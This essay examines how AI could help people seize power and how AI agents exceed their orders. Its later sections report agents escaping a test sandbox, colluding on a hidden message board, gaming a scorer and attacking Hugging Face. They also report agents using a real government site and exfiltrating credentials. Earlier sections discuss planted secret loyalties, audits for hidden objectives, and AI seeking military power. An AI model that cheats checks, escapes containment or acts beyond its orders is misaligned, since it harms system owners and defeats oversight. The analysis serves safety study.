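### Secret loyalties

Someone who can't openly command an army might try to make its software secretly loyal to him. The model would have to behave normally in tests, reach important institutions, and still act on his behalf when he needed it to. Someone with access to its training would have to plant the loyalty, so the likely culprits are a developer's executives, a few trusted engineers, or a foreign intelligence service that had infiltrated the company. A contractor or ministry that fine-tunes a model would have a similar opportunity. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal model could build the same loyalty into them.

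There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately built a hidden loyalty into a deployed model, but something resembling loyalty can appear by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should match its company's opinions, and the company changed the model's instructions. Users could catch this because Grok displayed its searches, but a loyalty designed to stay hidden would be much harder to spot.

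The best evidence on detecting hidden aims in a model comes from a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model requests, and it failed. A ministry that buys a closed model as a service has the same limited access.

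The experiment was easier than the real task in some ways, because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody had destroyed the training data. Colleagues may be the better safeguard, because planting a loyalty takes computing time and changes to training files, and in a well-run company several people would have to approve both.

### Exclusive access to the strongest models

A group could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else, even if the model had no special loyalty. It might use the model to design weapons, break into networks or plan further ahead than its opponents. The leaders of the most advanced developer could attempt this, and so could officials who had taken control of that developer.

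The group would need a large lead and would have to hide its use of the models from outsiders. In 2026 no supplier seemed to have such a lead in ordinary military work, since the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. That could change if AI began to do most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow quickly instead of shrinking. Outsiders might notice that a company was using huge amounts of computing power that customer demand did not explain, though its engineers would probably notice sooner.

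However, the group would still need people or machines to carry out the model's plans, for example to occupy a parliament. Exclusive access is therefore most dangerous when combined with one of the other routes.

### Whether the worst people rise to the top

Few people would attempt any of this, but Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that those most likely to try are also more likely than most people to reach positions that would let them. They are concerned with narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They point out that dictators with such traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and they fear that advanced technology would let a similar leader do much longer-lasting harm.

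History supports this only partly. Stalin and Mao never took personality tests, and inferring their traits from their crimes makes the argument partly circular. Looking only at famous tyrants also leaves out narcissists who governed tolerably and leaders without such traits who started terrible wars. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros made a fairer comparison in 2020, using experts' ratings of politicians in many countries, and found that leaders with autocratic tendencies scored higher on dark traits than other leaders. But the experts knew which politicians were autocrats, which may have influenced their ratings.

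Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined earlier research in 2019 and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders, and were slightly less effective as leaders. Most of that research concerned ordinary workplaces, which are very unlike a dictatorship.

A small advantage at each promotion can add up over a political career. Suppose 1 percent of people have strongly malevolent traits, a leader needs five promotions to reach the top, and each promotion multiplies the odds in favour of malevolent candidates by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, their share at the top is about 7 percent, or around 14 of the world's roughly 195 national leaders. If it is 1.1, their share is 1.6 percent, or about three leaders. Nobody has measured this factor for politicians, so the claim in Althaus and Baumann's essay that malevolent people "often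 rise to power" may be right or considerably exaggerated. Even the lower number is a concern if one of those three leaders controls an obedient automated army.

AI could also change which traits help a plotter. A conspirator who needs hundreds of officers has to win their trust over many years, and some of them will realise that he is deceiving them. If he needed only a few engineers and a data centre, he would have fewer people to deceive.

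Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop better psychological measures, which could in principle help keep such people out of office. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended", partly because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than on its top priorities. But requiring officeholders to pass a psychological test would be dangerous, because a government could use it to disqualify its rivals, much as Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents as mentally ill so that the state could lock them up.

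Malevolent use, as defined at the start, does not require a malevolent personality. A president who sincerely believes that only he can save the country may give the same orders as a sadist. Safeguards that restrain anyone in office therefore seem more useful than trying to identify malevolent people.

### Models that refuse illegal orders

If refusals by soldiers and officials protect a country, developers could try to make AI refuse too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents able to do computer-based tasks as well as human experts be designed to refuse illegal actions, no matter who orders them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that such agents are designed this way before entrusting them with public power.

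The proposal faces a legal difficulty because laws impose duties on persons, and an AI system isn't one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. The proposed solution is to give agents legal duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, draws an analogy with Spanish law, which can, for instance, treat an estate that nobody has yet inherited as a taxpayer even though it is not a legal person. A ministry could also avoid the problem by requiring its models to refuse to do anything that would be a crime for a human official in the same position.

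When Yoon declared martial law, a model could have refused to help lock members out of the National Assembly. The order to stop the Assembly from meeting was plainly illegal, because the constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law. The model would not have needed to judge whether the whole decree was lawful, which took the Constitutional Court months.

This suggests keeping the list of refusals short. Suppose a ministry's models receive a million instructions a day, ten of them unlawful, and wrongly refuse one in a thousand of the lawful ones. They would block about 1,000 lawful instructions a day to catch ten unlawful ones, and the ministry would soon switch the refusals off. If the models refused only a few extreme acts, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote, they would block far fewer lawful instructions. They could refer doubtful orders to a human lawyer, though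 a ruler might have chosen that lawyer.

The greater weakness is that rulers can change the law. A law-following model would have applied Hungary's new statute against Pride marches, for example. Such models protect much better against a sudden illegal seizure of power than against a government that gradually dismantles its opposition through new laws.

### Whether refusals hand power to the developer

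A serious objection to built-in refusals is that an army relying on a model gives a private company a say in what the army may do, because whoever trains the model decides what it refuses. The D.C. Circuit similarly held that a developer's restrictions could count as manipulating a system. The company could also abuse this power by training the model to refuse orders against the company's interests and describing this as respect for the law. An elected government could then find in a real emergency that its forces would not act.

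A soldier's refusal is different, because no single firm decides what every soldier will refuse to do. The objection is therefore strong against refusals that a developer chooses alone and keeps secret. But removing the refusals gives that power to whoever issues the orders, and in a self-coup that is the person the country needs protection from.

A leader with a fully obedient model is somewhat more dangerous than a company whose model only declines to act, because the leader can use the model to act, while the company can obstruct a government but can't govern in its place. Still, a country at war could lose because of such obstruction.

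In a reasonable compromise, the legislature would write the short list of orders that AI must refuse, the government would test those refusals, and no company could change them alone. The army could buy from several developers so that one faulty or partisan model would not paralyse it. This would not satisfy people who think soldiers' tools should never judge orders. Their position depends on human soldiers staying in enough posts to judge orders themselves, so an army would have to limit automation.

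### Audits, shared access and published rules

Law-following training does little against a secret loyalty, because a model that hides one may also hide its willingness to break the law. Audits address secret loyalties more directly. To be as effective as the successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment, auditors would need the weights and training records, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, and each audit creates another chance for someone to steal them. A developer's own staff can audit with less risk of theft, but they are poorly placed to catch their chief executive. Cleared outsiders working on the company's premises would probably be the best arrangement, though this would take time and money, and a failure to find a secret loyalty would not prove that the model has none.

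Sharing access among branches of government addresses the third route. If the legislature, the courts and the auditors have much weaker tools than the executive, they will struggle to check what it does with its models. Legislators with equally capable models could compare thousands of contracts or look for patterns in official records. Wider access also means more leaks and more people who might misuse the model, so the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, may be unsuitable for sharing. A state could instead require officials from two branches to approve each use of those capabilities. Shared access also doesn't give the legislature troops with which to resist the executive.

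Publishing the models' rules of behaviour is the easiest of these measures. A defence ministry could state publicly whose orders its models follow, which orders they refuse, and who can change this. Officers would then know in advance that an illegal order might fail, and outsiders could notice if the rules changed. Commanders can fairly object that an enemy would exploit the details, for example by putting up hospital signs if drones never fire near them. But this objection hardly applies to rules about domestic politics, since a foreign army gains nothing from knowing that American models won't help to close Congress. Audits are also needed, because a ministry could publish rules and then run a model that doesn't follow them.

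### One state project or several developers

Some people want governments to merge their leading AI developers into a single state project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for advanced AI. Supporters' main aims are usually to beat a rival and to protect the technology from spies, but a merger would also affect the risk of a coup.

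There is a good case that combining domestic AI developers into a single state project would help prevent people from using AI to seize power. A handful of unelected company executives now control the most capable models. A state project could vet its staff for security, host inspectors and answer to a legislature. Theft might be easier to prevent with only one set of model weights to guard. Domestic developers would also stop racing each other, which could leave more time for audits.

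The case against a single project is that it would combine the three routes. Its leaders would have exclusive access by design, and secrecy would keep most outsiders from checking what they did with it. A single loyalty planted in its AI could reach every agency. The project would already answer to the head of state, the person best placed to attempt a self-coup. Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single Western project in a 2024 essay, largely because it would concentrate power.

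A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the chance that insiders at any one project attempt to seize power, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk from n similar projects is then about npq. If p is 2 percent and q is 50 percent, a single project carries a risk of 1 percent. Five projects have five times as many potential plotters, but rivals with comparable models might expose or resist them. The total risk is 0.5 percent if that lowers q to 5 percent, but 2 percent if q falls only to 20 percent, in which case the single project is safer.

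On these assumptions, five projects are safer only if competition cuts an attempt's chance of success by more than a factor of five. That seems plausible while rivals' models are nearly as good, but much less plausible if one company is far ahead. The calculation also uses the same p for both cases. In a state project, p might be lower if vetting is good, or higher because control of the country's only advanced AI would attract more of the people Althaus and Baumann worry about.

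The risk from a state project therefore depends largely on who could inspect it and whether the head of state could dismiss those inspectors. The Pentagon's testing and oversight offices are thinly staffed, and a single project under that kind of oversight would probably make a coup easier. If the legislature had its own inspectors inside the project and its own access to the models, a state project could be safer than one dominant private company, though probably still riskier than several evenly matched developers that independent auditors could examine.

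## AI systems built to harm, and agents that exceed their orders

A president who uses an obedient model to close a parliament is misusing a system that works as intended. A system can also do harm because someone gave it a harmful aim, or because it pursues an aim that nobody chose. Researchers had written about both dangers for years but had very little to observe until 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests and left long records of what they had done.

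### Who might build a malevolent system

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI. Computer-security researchers often publish attacks so that others can prepare defences. Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted AI researchers to do the same, but left out details that would help a wrongdoer.

The paper lists eleven kinds of likely makers of harmful AI. Militaries come first, as possible developers of cyberweapons and robot soldiers, and governments second, because they may want to control people or bring down other governments. Further down are corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and even unethical AI safety researchers. The paper does not claim that the order reflects likelihood, and it calls the list far from comprehensive. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, had given a reason to think of militaries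 first, namely that they funded a majority of AI researchers. He cited no source, and the claim fits 2026 poorly because the Pentagon now buys its best models from commercial companies. But armed forces still have the money and the motive, and unlike a cult they can build weapons legally.

Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that someone building a malevolent AI benefits when no qualified experts review the project and outsiders can't see the code. They wanted an expert board to examine research proposals and slow down any that might lead to an uncontrolled general AI. They argue that the builder would try to prevent such a board, perhaps by spreading doubt about the danger or by persuading one small country to stay out of a treaty. A secret project could also cite trade secrets, copyright or "national security" to avoid scrutiny. They add that carelessness could make a system dangerous even without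 malice, for example if someone released it onto the internet untested or put it in charge of nuclear weapons.

A classified programme with little oversight would be a good place to hide a malevolent system, but that does not show that anyone has built one. The paper describes no real case of a malevolent AI and does not compare secret projects with open ones. Its evidence on secrecy comes from computer security, where experts distrust systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work.

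The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is better evidence. It was large and ran for years after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues is also better evidence, because only the team without inside access failed to find the hidden aim.

Openness helps less with AI than with ordinary software, because a programmer can read published code but learns much less from a list of weights. Pistono and Yampolskiy also concede that published code would help unskilled people turn a safe AI into a malevolent one, and they offer no solution. They welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit, as "a promising step in the right direction", but a decade later OpenAI kept its best models closed and supplied models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

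### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

Yampolskiy sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. That gives eight pathways, shown here with some of his examples.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a cyberweapon, or a saboteur corrupts the training data | Someone hacks a safe system or orders it to commit crimes |
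| By mistake | The designers give it goals that conflict with human values | It misunderstands a command |
| Environment | People run a system from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A cosmic ray changes a bit in its memory |
| Independently | It develops its own goals while improving itself | It behaves well for years, then turns on people |

Yampolskiy worries most about AI that is made malevolent on purpose. He argues that a hostile designer can build in every other kind of fault, so such a system can be at least as dangerous as any other. He considers the scenario familiar from films, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, probably the least likely path to dangerous AI.

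That is a sound point about the worst case, but it does not show which pathway will do the most harm. If a malevolent system did 100 times as much damage as a badly designed one but appeared 1,000 times less often, bad design would do ten times as much harm overall. Yampolskiy gives no frequencies, and *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that he meant to cover every path regardless of its likelihood or severity. *The AI risk repository* (2024) took his scheme as its starting framework because it was simple, comprehensive and often cited. Those are good reasons to use it for sorting risks, but they don't support his ranking.

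The "on purpose" row also includes military drones and robot soldiers, so any effective weapon could count as malevolent AI. Yampolskiy wrote that a system built to enforce liberal democracy might seem malevolent to the Islamic State, and vice versa. He called telling malevolent AI from a merely better weapon an important problem. The distinction again depends on legitimate authority rather than the weapon's design.

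### Whether an AI would arm itself

Pistono and Yampolskiy thought a malevolent AI would avoid open military force, because armies are hard to hide. They expected it to stay unnoticed and perhaps set governments against one another. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger argued in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an AI able to improve its own design would seek military means, even if its makers had built it to do good.

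Their argument begins with an AI that has an unlimited goal, such as making as many people happy as possible. Its owners might switch it off, a government might seize it, or a rival laboratory might build an AI with different goals. Whatever its goal, the AI will achieve more if none of them can stop it, so it has a reason to gain power over them and acquire the weapons needed to do so. An AI with modest goals lacks that reason, but they expect it to lose to an AI that has it, unless it too adopts military goals until the contest is over. They compare this to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime.

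Turchin and Denkenberger's disagreement with Pistono and Yampolskiy is partly about terminology. Turchin and Denkenberger define military means as anything that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiation. Under that definition, an AI that blackmailed a single engineer would be using military means, so their conclusion is easier to reach than it sounds.

The most doubtful premise is that the AI has an unlimited goal. People build most AI systems for limited jobs, and conquering others would not help a system route this week's cargo. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI without a drive for world domination would probably affect events too little to matter. That seems wrong, since software with no such drive already helps to choose bombing targets. They also cite a model in which rational agents trade for as long as they gain more from trade than from force. If fighting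 brings heavy losses and rivals are evenly matched, trade could be the better option most of the time.

The argument also depends on there being several AIs of similar strength, because a single, vastly superior one might win with hardly any violence. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times in the same year, the first two successes would typically come about eight hours apart. They admit that most of the teams then working on AI were not trying to build general AI. With five teams, the average gap would be 365 ÷ 6, or about 61 days, which might give the first AI time to pull far ahead.

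Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether an AI would improve itself, arguing that one able to do so would have much the same reasons as people to fear a more capable successor. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that a new version might resist the old one's attempts to switch it off, but they expect the AI to work on controlling its successors rather than decide not to create them. If it had close rivals, competition might push it to create a successor before it could control one, as competition pushes states and laboratories now.

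Their evidence is mostly historical analogy. Christian empires fought wars in the name of a religion of love, and the Soviet Union spent on weapons what it might have spent on its workers. These cases show that people with benevolent aims can end up heavily armed, but they are weak evidence about software, which may not have those people's fears and ambitions.

In their chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger expect military projects to have an early advantage, because an AI whose owners want it to gain power does not have to escape from them first. The harmful aim would then come from the owners, so the claim matters for states even if no AI ever has ambitions of its own. Companies, not armies, have built the strongest models so far, but Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a government could take over civilian research once it saw a decisive military use, as happened at the start of the Manhattan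 Project.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It reduced the models' safeguards for the test and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, from the Greek news site Newsbeast, reports that 688 of these agents, or about 57 percent, joined the attack.

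These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and published its own technical report on the same day. According to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, accounted for only about 5 percent of the malicious activity.

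OpenAI missed a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and in early July their activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, cleared the messages and resumed testing on 7 July. The Russian magazine Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the agents were communicating again by the next day. After the attack, OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

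The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly, and Xakep reports that 93 percent of the discussion on the board concerned those 198. That is about 47 times as much discussion per task as for the others. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept false solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and that they spent days trying to get it past the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

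Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of the test and took part anyway. Very few refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that declined and described what another was doing as malicious. This matters for the hope that models might refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do, because one refusal did not stop hundreds of other agents, and nobody at OpenAI was reading the board when the refusal could have served as a warning.

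The agents also organised themselves more than anyone had planned. One issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would make them fail their own tests but might help the others. Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that a group of AIs could be dangerous even if each was safe alone. The incident does not quite confirm this, because these agents were already running with reduced safeguards.

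For the independent investigation, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were "not confident" they would have detected any. The basic counts are probably sound, since both companies' models and ordinary software can tally messages, but conclusions about the agents' reasons deserve more caution.

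In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported similar incidents, according to the Indian Express. In a milder case, an Anthropic agent that was supposed to fill in a test copy of a US visa form found that the copy did not work and used the real State Department website instead. This produced 20 incomplete applications between May and August, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

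### Why overreach is not evidence of malice

An agent can break into a company to improve a test score without intending to harm the company. If the obstacle to a high score disappeared, an agent that sought only the score would no longer have a reason to attack, while a malicious agent still would. The distribution of the agents' messages suggests that they were pursuing the score, because they paid little attention to the tasks they could solve. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one agent also reached infrastructure connected with the makers of the test, which suggests that it was still pursuing its assignment after leaving the test environment. Similarly, the visa agent left its test site only because the form there was broken.

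The behaviour was still harmful, and Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whatever the reason for it. The agents were not simply confused, since they recognised a limit and crossed it anyway. They had apparently learned in training to value the score over the rules. If so, they acquired an aim that their makers did not intend, and they went back to it after OpenAI had cleared their messages. In a weapon or a hospital, an agent indifferent to harm could kill people just as a hostile one could.

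OpenAI also found cheating outside the hacking tests, in tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, said this suggested a deeper problem, Newsbeast reported. He may be right, but a general habit of cheating is different from a wish to do damage. It is also different from emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects, although similar training processes might contribute to both.

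Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed, writing that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries about an outcome that would not require malice, since a much more capable system that ignores limits could take control of important institutions simply to finish its task. But a takeover would require agents to keep pursuing an aim well beyond a single test while people tried to stop them, and the July records contain little evidence about whether they would. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should find out, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months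 and would need much deeper access than the investigators had.

The test conditions also make it hard to predict how often such behavior will occur elsewhere. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, weakened their safeguards and given them tasks that may have been impossible. An agent that sorts maintenance records wouldn't normally face these conditions, though impossible tasks are common in real work. A logistics officer may ask for a delivery plan that the available trucks can't carry out, and an agent that has learned to satisfy a scorer might change the truck numbers.

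### A personal agent on a Pentagon network

In October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly ran on the system for about two months with administrator access. It appears to have sent the contractor's login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). The network was unclassified, but the system held sensitive information.

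WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and Accenture rejects the story. "These allegations were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit," the company said. It would not say who had investigated, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), and it did not make clear whether it denied that the connection existed or only that anyone had broken the rules. The Pentagon does not comment on its networks. There is no public evidence that hackers used the information or that anyone reached a classified system.

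If the sources are right, the contractor made the most important mistake by giving an agent access to a system in order to save time. The agent then used an outside service that it should never have been able to reach from there. The episode would also show that banning a supplier may achieve little, since one contractor with a personal subscription could apparently bring Claude back into the Pentagon's systems after the Pentagon had gone to court to keep it out.

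### What armed forces should expect from agents

At first the Pentagon seems to have given models little freedom. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude was not connected to weapons or other means of acting on a target, which the military calls "effectors". This is changing, and in May 2026 Emil Michael predicted that tools that find and repair security flaws without human oversight would become more standard, according to Defense One (2026).

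The department's staff have created more than 100,000 custom agents, so even very rare failures could happen regularly. If each agent carries out ten tasks a day, and one task in a million leads to an action nobody authorised, the agents will take about one such action a day. Most would be minor, such as a stray visa form. But the failures may not be independent, because agents could learn from one another, as OpenAI's agents did.

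The AI Now Institute advises against any use of agents in national security. It especially opposes agents that take in untrusted data and can also run code or reach sensitive systems, because someone could plant instructions in the data. This is a serious problem for intelligence agencies, since their enemies wrote much of what they read. The advice is probably too strict for cyber defence, though, where an attacker's agents may work faster than any human defender. A more practical rule would separate the two abilities, so that an agent that reads intercepted messages can't run code or send anything out, and an agent that repairs networks never sees the messages.

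Other precautions follow from what went wrong in July. OpenAI blames the attack partly on agents that kept working on tasks they had judged impossible. An armed force can test whether an agent reports that it can't do a job, and can reward it for saying so. The Pentagon wants models that rarely refuse, but training a model not to decline orders could also discourage it from admitting failure, so testers should check for this. An agent's permissions should expire when its task ends, and it should not be able to alter the logs.

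Agents built for attack raise the hardest questions, because their purpose is to break into other people's systems. According to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that the most urgent military danger from AI is military cyber agents that can plan and carry out whole operations and copy themselves, and that this danger doesn't require superintelligence. That ranking is debatable, given how many people AI-assisted bombing has already killed. But such an agent would combine both of the dangers in this section. A state would give it a harmful aim, perhaps for legitimate reasons, and it could then pursue that aim against targets the state never chose.

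The victim of such an attack would have trouble telling whether the agent had exceeded its orders or followed them. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents' work, even with full access to its records. A foreign ministry that found an American military agent in its network would not have the agent's records, and the developer might not have them either if the agent came from a classified system.
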